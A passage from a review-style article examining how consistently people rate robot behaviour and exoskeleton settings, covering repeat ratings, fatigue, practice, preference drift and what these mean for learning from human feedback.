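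Raters in *PROVE* (2026) followed a fixed rule about physical completion and judged mainly from the final frames, so the question usually had a factual answer. Raters in *R2S-Eval* (2026) weighed smoothness, effort and success against each other. If three people choose between two options and agree unanimously 80% of the time, any two of them agree about 87% of the time on average. That is higher than the 79% rate at which people using the plain screen in the study by Lyu and colleagues agreed with themselves. But a third of the *R2S-Eval* pairs compared a success with a failure, while every video in the can experiment showed a success.

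The experts in *Eval-Actions* (2026) knew whether each attempt had succeeded before they scored it, which must have made their scores more similar. The falling kappa in *RoboGaze* (2026) suggests that clip length also matters, since raters have more to notice and remember in a long clip. The can videos lasted up to eight seconds, and the clips of the arm lasted three.

### Careless answers and remembered answers

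Online workers have a reason to hurry, because finishing sooner raises their hourly pay. Yu and colleagues paid everyone the same and, to keep out automated clickers, accepted only workers with at least 50 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate. They wanted to know what ordinary people's feedback is like, so they didn't limit the study to the site's top-rated workers.

If one in five of the binary raters clicked at random, their answers would match half the time, and the others would have to repeat about 83% of theirs to bring the average to 76.3%. The average would then noticeably understate how consistent attentive raters are.

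Random clicking can't plausibly account for the low exact-match figure for scalar ratings. If attentive workers gave the same number half the time, about 60% of the group would have had to click at random to bring the average down to 25.2%. Most of the mismatches probably come from attentive workers who couldn't tell a 6 from a 7.

Researchers can use repeated comparisons to remove careless workers, but a few repeats make a weak filter. *LiveSVG* (2026), a paper on computer animation, put two repeats in each batch and dropped workers who contradicted themselves on more than half of their repeats. A worker who did one batch would be dropped only for contradicting themselves on both, which someone choosing at random would do just one time in four.

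Memory, by contrast, can make raters look more consistent than they are, because a rater who recognises a pair may repeat her earlier choice. Lyu and colleagues made all their pairs from 30 videos, so each person saw a typical video about seven times. About one repeat in ten would also have repeated one of the previous five pairs, which a rater with the plain screen had seen roughly a minute earlier. If raters answered two of the ten repeats from memory, their 79% consistency overall would correspond to 74% on the other eight.

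Memory is less likely to explain the high navigation figures, because few people could remember one score among two thousand. It is also a less likely explanation for the button-pressing arm, because even experts hadn't noticed the repeated clips.

Longer delays reduce the problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of written answers and judged some of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this difference, although with so few comparisons it could be chance. Reading text is also a different task from watching a robot, so the lower overall figure can't show how much the delay mattered.

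### Repeat ratings since 2025

Newer robotics studies have begun to include repeats, mostly as a quality check. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) followed up the 2021 navigation study. In the newer study, 49 raters watched videos of a robot crossing a room and used a slider to score the whole journey, taking into account a written description of the robot's errand. Every survey contained 15 control clips, five of which appeared twice.

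Only 34 people scored all the control clips. Eight of them agreed with themselves barely better than chance (a weighted kappa below 0.1), and the researchers threw out their ratings. After a further check against the group's average answers, 22 raters remained.

Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study, in which all four raters scored above 0.7 on both questions. The contrast suggests that figures from a few committed people don't apply to a larger group. But the two studies also used different versions of kappa, and five repeats are very few. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues warn that small changes in a rater's answers could greatly change her score, which is why they set such a low threshold. Some of the eight may have been reasonable raters who happened to do badly on five clips.

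Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, used repeated scenes to give more consistent raters more influence instead of removing inconsistent ones. Ten people looked at pictures of 1,800 everyday scenes and ticked which of five actions they would like a robot to take. Twenty scenes appeared twice without warning. Each rater's weight in the overall results was the share of their tick-or-no-tick decisions that stayed the same when a scene was repeated.

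That weighting penalizes inconsistency only mildly. People ticked 2.24 of the five actions on average, and someone who ticked that many at random would still repeat about half of her decisions. She would therefore keep about half the weight of a perfectly consistent rater, even though her answers contained no information. Subtracting chance agreement first, as kappa does, would bring her weight close to zero.

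People can repeat their answers almost perfectly when the question leaves little room for judgement. In *RoboInF* (2026), one person marked up 16 recordings of robots twice, at least a day apart, and picked the same video frame for 22 of 24 landmarks. Raters in *StrideWorld* (2026) watched computer-generated journeys through scenes and gave identical answers on 81 of 82 repeats in one task and 95 of 100 in another. However, locating a landmark is more like measuring than stating a preference, and robots that learn from human ratings usually need preferences.

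## How consistent are people who wear the robot?

Someone wearing an exoskeleton feels one setting at a time, so she has to compare it with her memory of the previous setting, while people who watch a robot on a screen can see two clips side by side. Tucker and colleagues asked wearers to compare each way of walking only with the one just before it, because people had difficulty remembering more than two.

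What the wearer is judging also changes. A recording is the same every time it plays, but a powered ankle brace has to predict when each step will end, and the wearer's steps vary. People also adapt their walking to the device. Peng, Acosta-Sojo and colleagues (2022) found in *Actuation Timing Perception of a Powered Ankle Exoskeleton* that the same change in timing altered some people's ankle movement about three times as much as other people's. When two wearers disagree about a setting, each may therefore be accurately reporting how it feels to them.

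Two research groups working with ankle exoskeletons had people repeat their judgements, and they came to opposite conclusions.

### Steady choices and unsteady scores

In *The Role of User Preference in the Customized Control of Robotic Exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), 24 people tuned an ankle exoskeleton by touching points on a blank grid as they walked on a treadmill. One axis controlled torque, which is how strongly the device twisted the ankle. The other controlled when the twist came in the gait cycle, which runs from one heel strike to the next by the same foot. Nobody told the wearers what they were adjusting, according to *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, a University of Michigan news article about the study. First-time wearers took about one minute and 45 seconds on average to settle on a favourite setting.

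When people repeated the search, their choices had an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres in torque and 1.5% of the gait cycle in timing. Preferred torque ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres across people, a spread of 11.5. Multiplying 1.7 by 2.77 gives a repeatability coefficient of 4.7 newton-metres, less than half that spread. One search is therefore enough to distinguish someone who likes a strong push from someone who likes a gentle one.

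El Husaini, Maberry and Martin (2023), in *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, got a much worse result. Fourteen first-time wearers walked for three minutes with each of about ten settings, which differed in how stiffly the device pulled the ankle toward a target angle and how fast that target moved. After each walk, the wearer marked her comfort on a 100 mm line that also showed her previous mark. After trying every setting, she repeated them all in the same order, with at least 45 minutes between the two trials of each setting.

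The repeatability coefficient was 39 mm, whereas it is usually 12 to 20 mm for pain surveys that use the same kind of line. The typical wearer used only about 40 mm of the line for all her answers, so two marks for the same setting could be almost as far apart as her best and worst scores.

El Husaini and colleagues found that 75% of repeat marks fell within 20 mm of the original, and they took this to mean that the scale could pick up a signal. But a person who scattered her marks evenly and at random over a 40 mm stretch would also get 75% of them within 20 mm. Her repeatability coefficient would be about 32 mm, close to the median of 33 mm for individual wearers.

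The table compares both studies with what random answers would produce. For torque, it assumes the grid covered at least 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, since people chose settings across that range.

| | Ingraham and colleagues | El Husaini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers | 24 | 14 |
| What they repeated | The search for a favourite setting | A comfort score for a given setting |
| Time per setting | About 5 seconds | 3 minutes |
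| Free to go back to an earlier setting? | Yes | No |
| Typical standard deviation of repeats | 1.7 newton-metres | 12 mm |
| Standard deviation from random answers | At least 3.3 newton-metres | About 12 mm |

Repeated torque choices were at most about half as scattered as random choices would have been, while repeated comfort scores were about as scattered as random scores.

### Did the wearers at least get the order right?

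A person can use a scale erratically and still know which of two settings feels better. El Husaini and colleagues tested this by classifying each mark as higher than, lower than or unchanged from the mark in the previous trial, treating differences of less than 2 mm as unchanged. The settings came in the same order in both rounds, so each wearer made the same comparisons twice.

For comfort, 60 of 125 comparisons matched, or 48%. With three possible answers, a third would match by chance if people used all three equally often. They nearly did, and the exact figure from the published counts is 33.3%, so

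kappa = (0.48 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.22

A second question asked how helpful the exoskeleton was as the foot pushed off the ground. Answers were slightly less consistent, with 46% matching and a kappa of 0.19. People who compared robot videos on a plain screen in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues had a kappa of about 0.58.

Even 0.22 may overstate how consistently the wearers judged the direction of a change, because some of the matches were two answers of "no change". In 65 of the comfort comparisons, the wearer reported a change both times, giving the same direction in 39 (60%) and opposite directions in 26. Coin tosses would produce at least 39 matches in about 7% of experiments, so this is weak evidence that the wearers could rank neighbouring settings at all.

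### Why did the two studies disagree?

El Husaini and colleagues were somewhat surprised by their result, because earlier studies of exoskeletons and adjustable prosthetic legs, including the one by Ingraham and colleagues, had indicated that people can reliably choose the setting they prefer. El Husaini's team suggests several explanations.

One possible explanation is that comfort is only part of preference. Someone might choose a setting because it feels stable or saves effort, without having a firm view about its comfort. The study's data give this idea little support. The researchers expected more consistent answers when they asked how helpful the push-off was, because that question was more specific, but those answers had a larger repeatability coefficient (46 mm) than the answers about comfort.

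In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe, Chappell and colleagues also asked about different qualities separately. Nine stroke survivors wore a device that electrically stimulates the leg muscles, and compared settings for safety, comfort and assistance. The researchers discarded any set of answers with a trend that suggested order bias, such as always favouring the first option. They kept all nine sets for comfort and all nine for safety, but only seven for assistance. These results don't suggest that comfort is unusually hard to judge, though nine people are too few to rank the three qualities by difficulty, and passing this test doesn't show that a rater is consistent.

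The freedom to explore is a better explanation. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the study by Ingraham and colleagues tried about 26 settings in the first block of trials. They could switch between a promising setting and its neighbours within seconds. A final choice therefore drew on many impressions, while each comfort score came from a single walk. If nine independent and equally noisy impressions contribute to a choice, averaging them cuts the scatter to a third. A person could therefore be just as unreliable from moment to moment in both studies and still produce much steadier results by tuning.

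Long trials also give people time to get used to a setting. Some wearers told El Husaini and colleagues that they felt a difference at first but could no longer feel it by the end of the three minutes. The mark from the previous trial was still on the screen, but it showed only their score, not how that setting had felt more than three minutes earlier.

Shorter trials might fix this, but El Husaini and colleagues point out that they would capture only a first impression. This also limits what we can conclude from participants' consistent choices in the study by Ingraham and colleagues. A person may pick nearly the same torque each time she has five seconds to judge it and still be unsure how she feels about that torque after walking for an hour.

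Wearers may also have changed their minds between rounds. For six of the 14, the most comfortable region moved toward moderate settings in the second round. El Husaini and colleagues doubt that this happened because wearers used the scale differently, for example after learning what real discomfort felt like. That should have left the comparisons between neighbouring settings the same, but they changed. General fatigue doesn't explain the shift well either, since average comfort fell by only 5 mm. Ingraham and colleagues also found that first-time wearers came to like more torque with experience, but their choices were still fairly repeatable.

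### Can wearers feel the difference?

The settings may have been too similar. To find out how small a change people can notice, Peng and colleagues had 14 people walk in powered ankle exoskeletons and varied when the device began to push. In each trial, the wearer took five strides with each of two timings, then said whether the timings were equal or different. After an answer of "different", the next pair was closer together, and after "equal" it was further apart. In about a quarter of the trials, the two timings were identical.

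The researchers fitted each person's answers with this curve:

P("different") = α + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the gap between the two timings and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The false-alarm rate α is how often the person says "different" when nothing has changed. The threshold m is the gap at which she says "different" at a rate halfway between α and 100%.

The threshold averaged 2.8% of a stride, or about 30 milliseconds if a stride lasts 1.1 seconds. The false-alarm rate averaged 34%, so an average wearer says "different" about 67% of the time at the threshold and 34% of the time when there is no difference.

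A false-alarm rate of 34% means low self-consistency. If a wearer compares the same two identical timings twice and answers independently each time, her answers will match about 55% of the time (0.34² + 0.66²). Her judgment is not the only source of this inconsistency. The device's timing was off by roughly 0.4% of a stride on average, and natural variation in her steps could make an unchanged setting feel new. Some participants also said they were unsure what to answer when two timings felt similar.

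Peng and colleagues' participants often reported a difference when there was none, which weakens an argument by El Husaini and colleagues. Before each survey in the comfort study, El Husaini and colleagues asked the wearer whether she had felt any change from the previous trial, and copied her old scores if she said no. They reasoned that people who couldn't feel a difference should therefore have given the same score. But a wearer who wrongly reported a change would have moved on to the scale and marked it in an arbitrary direction, which would produce the kind of reversals they found.

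The 2.8% threshold applies to timing, but they varied stiffness and target speed, so we can't tell how many of their settings were too close. The order of the settings probably made the differences harder to feel, because it followed a rough spiral through the possible combinations and would often have put neighbouring settings one after the other. Choe and colleagues instead arranged their 25 settings to keep consecutive ones far apart, so that people could feel the change.

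Wearers can choose a setting more consistently than they can tell two similar settings apart. In the timing result from Ingraham and colleagues, the standard deviation was 1.5% of the gait cycle, so two choices by the same person typically differ by about 2.1% (1.5 times the square root of 2). That is below the threshold most people can reliably notice. A wearer could still choose this consistently by noticing when the push is clearly too early and when it is clearly too late, then aiming for the middle. She can't do that when she is only comparing two similar settings.

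Exploration and small differences are therefore the most convincing explanations, and both could easily contribute. The evidence is indirect because the two studies used different devices, people and questions, and neither research team tried both methods on the same wearers.

### Checking the setting that the computer chose

Most researchers who personalize exoskeletons let a computer learn what the wearer likes, then check whether the wearer prefers its choice to an alternative. They don't ask the same question twice. Tucker and colleagues ran an early check of this kind in 2019, using blind rankings. One of the three wearers also ranked gaits blind after tuning two pairs of features, and those rankings matched the predictions too.

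*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six features at once, including step length, step width and the tilt of the pelvis. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) tried to map everything a wearer liked and disliked instead of only finding a favourite. Later researchers used the same general approach on other devices. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), the computer tuned four features of an ankle exoskeleton. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025), it tuned six features of a hip exoskeleton.

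| Study | Wearers | Check | Blind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | Rank three step lengths | Yes | All three rankings matched |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | Learned gait against random gaits, four times each | Wearers didn't know the check had begun | Learned gait won 20 of 24 |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 3 | Label ten new gaits each | Wearers didn't know the check had begun | Most labels within one category of the prediction |
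| *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, 2023 | 13 | Learned settings against random ones | Not stated in the abstract | Learned settings preferred 88% of the time |
| Ramella and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | Learned profile against altered versions | Random order, blinding not stated | Mostly passed, but failed for four people when rise times changed |
| Schäfer and colleagues, 2026 | 11 | No repeat of the tuning | No, wearers saw the torque curve | No consistency result |

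The 20 wins out of 24 in the 2020 experiment are hard to explain by luck, since random choices would do that well less than once in a thousand experiments. Four of the six people chose the learned gait all four times, one chose it three times, and one chose it only once.

These results also allow a rough estimate of self-consistency. Suppose a wearer has an 83% chance of preferring the learned gait in every pair. If she answered each pair twice, independently, her answers would match with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%. If some pairs were easier than others, the same 83% average would imply more matches, so 72% is a minimum. The same calculation for the 88% in the ankle study gives at least 79%. Wearers could even be perfectly consistent, if the computer was wrong about the remaining pairs.

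Both minimums are well above the 60% of comfort comparisons that kept the same direction. But a random gait is often much worse than a favourite, so many of these choices would have been easy, as in the 2019 rankings. Wearers in the 2020 experiment could also try a gait as often as they liked before answering, and say they had no preference.

Li and colleagues' labels were a weaker test. Wearers rated each gait very bad, bad, neutral or good, and the researchers left out gaits they predicted would be very bad. If the predictions were spread evenly over the other three categories, someone choosing labels at random would land within one category of the prediction about two-thirds of the time. None of the ten gaits had appeared in training, so the check also couldn't measure whether wearers would give the same gait the same label twice. Li and colleagues list the high noise in people's labels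 as a limitation and propose a study to measure it directly.

A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one. Ramella and colleagues had each wearer make 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds with each option and 5 seconds without assistance in between. They then checked the profile the computer had learned by changing its peak torques by 2 newton-metres or its timings by 7% of the gait cycle. For four of the eight people, the check failed when the researchers changed the rise time, which is how long the torque takes to reach its peak.

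Ramella and colleagues conclude that people care less about rise time once the strength and timing of the peak suit them. That is plausible, and it would make this another case of differences too small to feel. But the computer may also have learned the wrong rise time. Twelve answers are not many for estimating the importance of six features, and the reward function was a weighted sum, so a longer rise time had to be either always better or always worse. The function could not represent a wearer who preferred a rise time in the middle, and such a wearer could reject the learned profile every time and still be consistent.

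Schäfer and colleagues came closest to repeating the self-tuning experiment by Ingraham and colleagues, but each person tuned the robot only once, so the study could not show whether they would choose the same settings again. The 11 participants used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton and took 10.9 minutes on average to find a favourite. Even a second session would have been a poor test of whether they could find the same settings by feel alone, because they saw the torque curve on a monitor and could have recreated it from memory.

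Moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride had no significant effect on the energy that people saved. Within that range, a wearer who cared mainly about effort would have little reason to prefer one setting to another, and so might settle on different timings on different days.

The 2023 ankle study may already contain the data for a better test. Each of its 13 participants completed three trials, and the researchers published the settings that people chose during the trials. If each trial was a fresh search, anyone could use these data to check whether the same person ended up near the same four settings each time.

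## What changes as a session goes on, and from one session to the next?

Suppose someone testing an exoskeleton picks a stronger push in her third trial than in her first. She may be tired and want more help, she may have learned to walk with the device, or she may have changed her mind about what feels good. She needs a rest if she is tired and a new setting if her preference has changed, but a researcher with only an early and a late answer can't tell which explanation is right.

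Raters who watch videos pose the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that familiarity with a task can make people's answers more accurate, and that fatigue or boredom can change how much mental effort they make. Both can happen in the same half-hour, and if practice and fatigue cancel out, a rater's consistency will stay level even though her familiarity with the task and her effort have changed.

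### How to tell fatigue, practice and drift apart

Four hypothetical raters judge the same clips as good or bad at the start of a session and again at the end. Each gives the same verdict both times on 80% of the clips. The last two columns show what would happen if the experimenter also repeated some clips after a short gap, once near the start and once near the end.

| Rater | Start against end | Short gap, near the start | Short gap, near the end |
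|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: errs on 11% of clips throughout | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tiring: no errors at the start, 20% at the end | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| Practising: 20% errors at the start, none at the end | 80% | 68% | 100% |
| Drifting: no errors, but her standard has changed for 20% of clips | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The figures assume that errors are random and independent. Comparing only the start with the end makes the four raters look identical, while comparing short-gap repeats distinguishes all of them. A rest break would also help tell them apart, because the tiring rater should recover after it, while the effects of practice and drift should mostly remain.

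The experimenter also has to shuffle the clips, because if the hardest ones come last, a rater will look tired even when they aren't. Even the short gap between repeats has to be long enough that people don't repeat their answers from memory.

Yu and colleagues repeated every clip of their button-pressing arm exactly 100 clips later, and El Husaini and colleagues repeated their exoskeleton settings in the original order, so neither experiment had repeats at clearly different delays. Lyu and colleagues had people compare videos of a robot moving cans and scattered the repeats through the session, which is closer to the design in the table.

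### Does fatigue make ratings worse?

Some people say that rating robots is tiring. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had just compared 36 pairs of videos, which took about 15 minutes on average. Three said they had felt bored and mentally exhausted, and one called the task "incredibly tedious". In the main experiment, people who used the plain screen rated the work 4.95 out of 7 for boredom on average, compared with 4.19 for those who used the new interface. The researchers report this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but they used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

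Lyu and colleagues also write that fatigue makes people's answers worse, but the interviews can't show this. Nine videos make exactly 36 different pairs, so presumably nobody in that group saw a pair twice, and there were no contradictions to count. In the main experiment, the researchers used inconsistency as a sign of fatigue. Their message after a mismatch opened with a question about whether the rater was tired, then suggested a break. But someone who had changed her priorities after watching more videos would have got the same message.

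As the session went on, people in both groups spent less time on each pair. The researchers conclude that participants were getting used to the task and to their own criteria. That is plausible, but people also speed up when they stop looking carefully. Participants with the new interface slowed down slightly at the end, which the researchers say may be because the pairs had become harder.

The experiment probably collected enough data for a rough test of whether consistency changes during a session, but the researchers published only the overall averages. The first repeat came after 15 pairs, and the others came every ten pairs after that. Comparing the first five repeats with the last five would give 105 answers per half for each group of 21 people. For the plain-screen group, that is enough to detect a change in consistency of about 11 percentage points.

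Even a clear drop in consistency in the second half would be ambiguous, though. Any earlier pair could be repeated, so the original was about eight pairs back on average at the first repeat and more than 50 back at the last. People might contradict themselves more at the end because they were tired, their standards had drifted, or they no longer remembered their first answer.

In the exoskeleton comfort study, scores showed no steady decline over about 20 walks. El Husaini and colleagues reason that if fatigue had been the main influence, comfort would have fallen from trial to trial regardless of the setting. The lack of decline is decent evidence against growing physical discomfort, but weaker evidence about whether people got tired of judging, because a tired rater might place her marks more carelessly without placing them lower. Checking the scatter of the marks would require several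 repeats of each setting, and every setting had only one.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), people labelled the actions of a game-playing program at different speeds. Their average comfort rating fell from 5.4 out of 7 at 1.5 seconds per action to 3.9 at half a second, and the share who thought they had marked every action correctly fell from 40% to 14%. These figures concern pace, not session length, and people's beliefs about their accuracy may be wrong. Most participants said they needed between 1.5 and 3 seconds or more per action, which suggests the simple precaution of giving raters at least that much time.

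In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied how much work it is to answer questions from a robot that feeds people. The participants were 14 people with limited mobility, three occupational therapists who imitated limited mobility, and 89 people without mobility limitations. Each person spent about an hour and a half answering simulated requests for help, such as naming a food, drawing a box around it or explaining why the robot had failed to pick it up. In most conditions, they answered while also doing sums or transcribing a video. After every request, they rated how demanding it had been.

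The researchers combined these ratings into a workload score, which averaged 0.40 for the people with limited mobility and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation was almost 0.3. They then fitted a formula that predicts a person's workload from the requests she has recently received, and programmed the robot to ask only when the likely benefit outweighed the predicted workload.

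In simulation, the robot asked for help 87% of the time when its workload formula was based on data from people without mobility limits, and 33% of the time when the data came from people with mobility limits. Its average success rate was 67% in the first case and 34% in the second. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the person would always name the best action when asked, however many requests she had already answered. Their formula therefore accounts for workload as a burden on the person but not as a reason her answers might become less reliable.

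A paper can also cite fatigue as a motive without measuring it. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) designed a program that asks for help only when a robot's learning stalls or gets worse, partly to avoid bursts of questions that might tire people. They tested it on a simulated arm, where it succeeded every time with about half as many questions as a robot that always asked. A program that asked at random did equally well. They report no human participants, so it is still unknown whether the steadier rhythm of questions would reduce fatigue.

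### The second half of the button-pressing experiment

The evidence that people's standards change is much stronger. Yu and colleagues compared each worker's average rating in the first and second rounds. They counted a change of more than half a point on the 0–10 scale, or more than 5 percentage points in the share of "good" verdicts, as a shift, and found that 74 of the 90 workers shifted.

Some of these shifts are noise. If a worker repeats 76.3% of her binary ratings and her changes are equally likely to go either way, her share of "good" verdicts will still move by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. Noise would therefore produce about 12 such shifts among the 45 binary raters, but there were 33. For scalar ratings, the published match rates suggest that the difference between a clip's first and repeat scores had a standard deviation of around 2.4 points. With that much noise,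 an average over 100 clips would move by more than half a point for only about two of 45 people, but it did for 41.

Using a stricter test that corrected for the large number of comparisons, the same researchers still found a significant change in 15 of the 45 binary raters and 27 of the 45 scalar raters. For a binary rater's change to be significant on this test, her share of "good" verdicts would usually have to shift by about 20 percentage points, which means changing at least 20 of her 100 answers. Shifts of that size in a third of the raters would account for more than a quarter of the contradictions in the binary group. So a good part of what looks like random inconsistency in this experiment came from individual raters shifting in one direction.

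Of the workers who shifted, 48 became more generous and 26 became stricter. If both directions were equally likely, an imbalance this large would occur in only about one in 70 experiments. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the robot to do well because the task was simple, but an expectation held from the start should have raised ratings in both halves.

Other explanations fit the timing better. By the second half, workers had watched three failed attempts, so an awkward sideways move may have looked less bad. They may have grown bored and settled into pressing "good". Nobody had told them the clips were repeats, so they may have assumed the robot had been learning and given it credit for progress. The experiment had one delay, no break and no questions about what workers were thinking, so it can't show which of these happened.

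The shift would make scores harder to interpret in real training, where the robot does improve, because rising scores could mean either a better robot or a more generous rater. A researcher could subtract each person's average for each session, but this would remove the robot's progress along with the shift.

A better solution is to mix some old clips into every session and see how their scores change. With 20 old clips and the same scatter of 2.4 points, the average change would have a standard error of about half a point. That is small enough to detect a rater who has become one point more generous, but not one who has shifted by half a point.

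### Exoskeleton wearers learn to like more help

Ingraham and colleagues found that first-time exoskeleton wearers came to like more torque. They also found that experienced wearers preferred much stronger assistance than the first-timers did (University of Michigan, 2022). According to the university's article about the study, such findings could help determine how often a device needs retuning.

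Experience explains both why first-timers asked for more help late in a session and why experienced users wanted more help. Tired legs could also explain the first result, and experienced users may have sought out exoskeletons because they enjoy strong assistance. But neither of these alternatives explains both results.

Results from longer training suggest a physical reason. Poggensee and Collins, in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, had 15 first-time wearers walk in ankle exoskeletons on six separate days. The first day was a short test. Each of the other five began with 72 minutes of training, followed by more tests. The researchers measured how much energy people used and modelled its decline with the formula

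energy cost = a + a₀ · e^(−ωt)

where t is the minutes of assisted walking so far, a is the level at which the cost settles, a₀ is the extra cost at the beginning, and ω is the speed of learning. The curve came within 5% of its final level after 109 minutes, much longer than most exoskeleton studies last.

On the first day, a standard pattern of assistance reduced people's energy use by an average of 10% compared with walking in the device while it applied no torque. After training, the same pattern reduced it by about 30% in two of the three training groups, but by only 17.5% in the group whose settings varied most during training. Because the assistance had not changed, the extra savings came from changes in how people walked.

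Poggensee and Collins observed that many participants disliked the assistance at first but liked it more by the end, though they didn't measure preferences directly. For some participants, a computer adjusted the device to reduce energy use, without taking anyone's opinion into account. The peak torque it chose grew slowly over the study, while the other settings stabilized in less time than the participants took to adapt. It is therefore quite possible that beginners who come to prefer more torque do so because what helps them has really changed.

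This could also help explain the inconsistent comfort scores in the study by El Husaini and colleagues. The researchers mapped which settings each wearer found comfortable in each round, and for 11 of the 14 people the two maps differed substantially. Participants walked for only about an hour in total. Their device was different, but if it took anywhere near 109 minutes to master, they were still learning when they scored each setting for the second time.

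The maps are weaker evidence of changing preferences than they look, because each rested on about ten very noisy marks, and two maps drawn from noise alone would also differ. El Husaini and colleagues propose adding a third round, which is a good test. If people's second and third scores agree better than their first and second, the early answers were unreliable because people were still getting used to the device.

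Other exoskeleton researchers describe the same trend less formally. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* states that experienced users can comfortably walk with larger torques than beginners. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, older adults found it hard at first to share control of their steps with a machine. Most said they felt more comfortable by the end of training, and some said they would rather walk in the exoskeletons than in normal shoes. They made these remarks to the researchers unprompted, so people who still disliked the device may have kept quiet.

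### Teaching the same robot five times

Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, studied how teaching changes over repeated sessions by having 40 students teach a robot the names of household objects. Each student came for five sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. In each session, they taught the robot five objects by showing it images and typing in names, then tested it by asking it to point to an object. Teaching is a different task from rating, but this is one of the few studies that follow the same people as they teach a robot over several sessions.

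Half the students had a robot that retained what it had learned, and the other half had one that largely forgot earlier objects whenever it learned new ones. Both robots found about half the objects in the first session. By the fifth, the robot that retained what it had learned still found 55%, while the other found 26%.

Session number alone had no significant effect on how many images students showed per object, how many rounds of teaching they started, or how often they retaught objects the robot had got wrong. The result for images was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.056), so these findings don't establish that people's teaching stays the same over time.

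A clearer change appeared among students who had programmed robots before and were teaching the forgetful robot. In the fifth session they showed it an average of 11.5 images per object, while students without that experience showed it 3.1. The groups also differed in the fourth session but not in the first three. Ayub and colleagues think the experienced students were trying to compensate for the robot's poor performance. But experience made no significant difference to how many objects the robots found. Only 20 people taught the forgetful robot, and fewer than half of all the participants had programmed a robot before, so the averages for experienced teachers come from very few people.

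The paper gives conflicting figures for how many students went back to objects from earlier sessions. Its results section reports 6 of 40, but the discussion gives 45%. The lower figure is probably right, because 45% of 40 is 18, which is the number of students who retaught an object from the current session.

The names the students chose give a small measure of their self-consistency. Seven of the 40 used more than one name for at least one object, such as "Milk Box" and "Milk Pouch" for the same carton, even though they had a sheet of paper to write the names on. Ten used one name for at least two different objects. "Cup", for example, could mean a green cup in the first session and a red one in the second. The students knew what they meant each time, but a robot that learned only from the labels would treat the milk carton as two objects and the two cups as one.

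### When the robot changes, so does the feedback

A rater's answers can also change because the robot's behavior changes. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed 62 people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, it added an ingredient correctly. In the others, it missed a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onions or added dishwasher pods. One group could rate the robot as good or bad, or tell it which movement to make. The other group typed feedback in their own words. Everyone also marked the part of the video their feedback was about.

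When the robot made a mistake, people in both groups marked a shorter stretch of video and gave more detailed feedback. People in the group with fixed options tended to judge the successful videos and to give instructions after a mistake. They also spent longer on the mistakes, but people who typed their feedback showed no sign of this.

Each person took part in a single session of about 15 minutes, and the researchers varied the order of the videos, so fatigue or practice is unlikely to have caused the differences. The differences also imply that feedback should change as a robot learns, from detailed corrections of particular moments to general praise. A researcher who saw only the dates of the answers might think the rater had become lazy, even though the feedback changed because the robot had stopped dropping onions.

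The dishwasher pods are an exception. Huang and colleagues expected people to see this mistake as serious, and they did, but more people responded to it with a plain "bad" than to any other mistake. One participant explained that the problem was the robot's failure to understand that the pods don't belong in food, rather than its movements, and that this is hard to teach with "move left". So less detailed feedback doesn't always mean that the rater has stopped caring.

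### What people believe about the robot

People may judge even identical behaviour differently if they have a different idea of what the robot can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using videos from a driving simulator. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips in which a car covered the same route lawfully. One clip in each pair showed faster driving in which a small mistake could end badly, and the other showed more cautious driving.

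Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015).

The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who saw the crash would be more likely to have given the more cautious answers, by a margin of 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the experiment doesn't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both.

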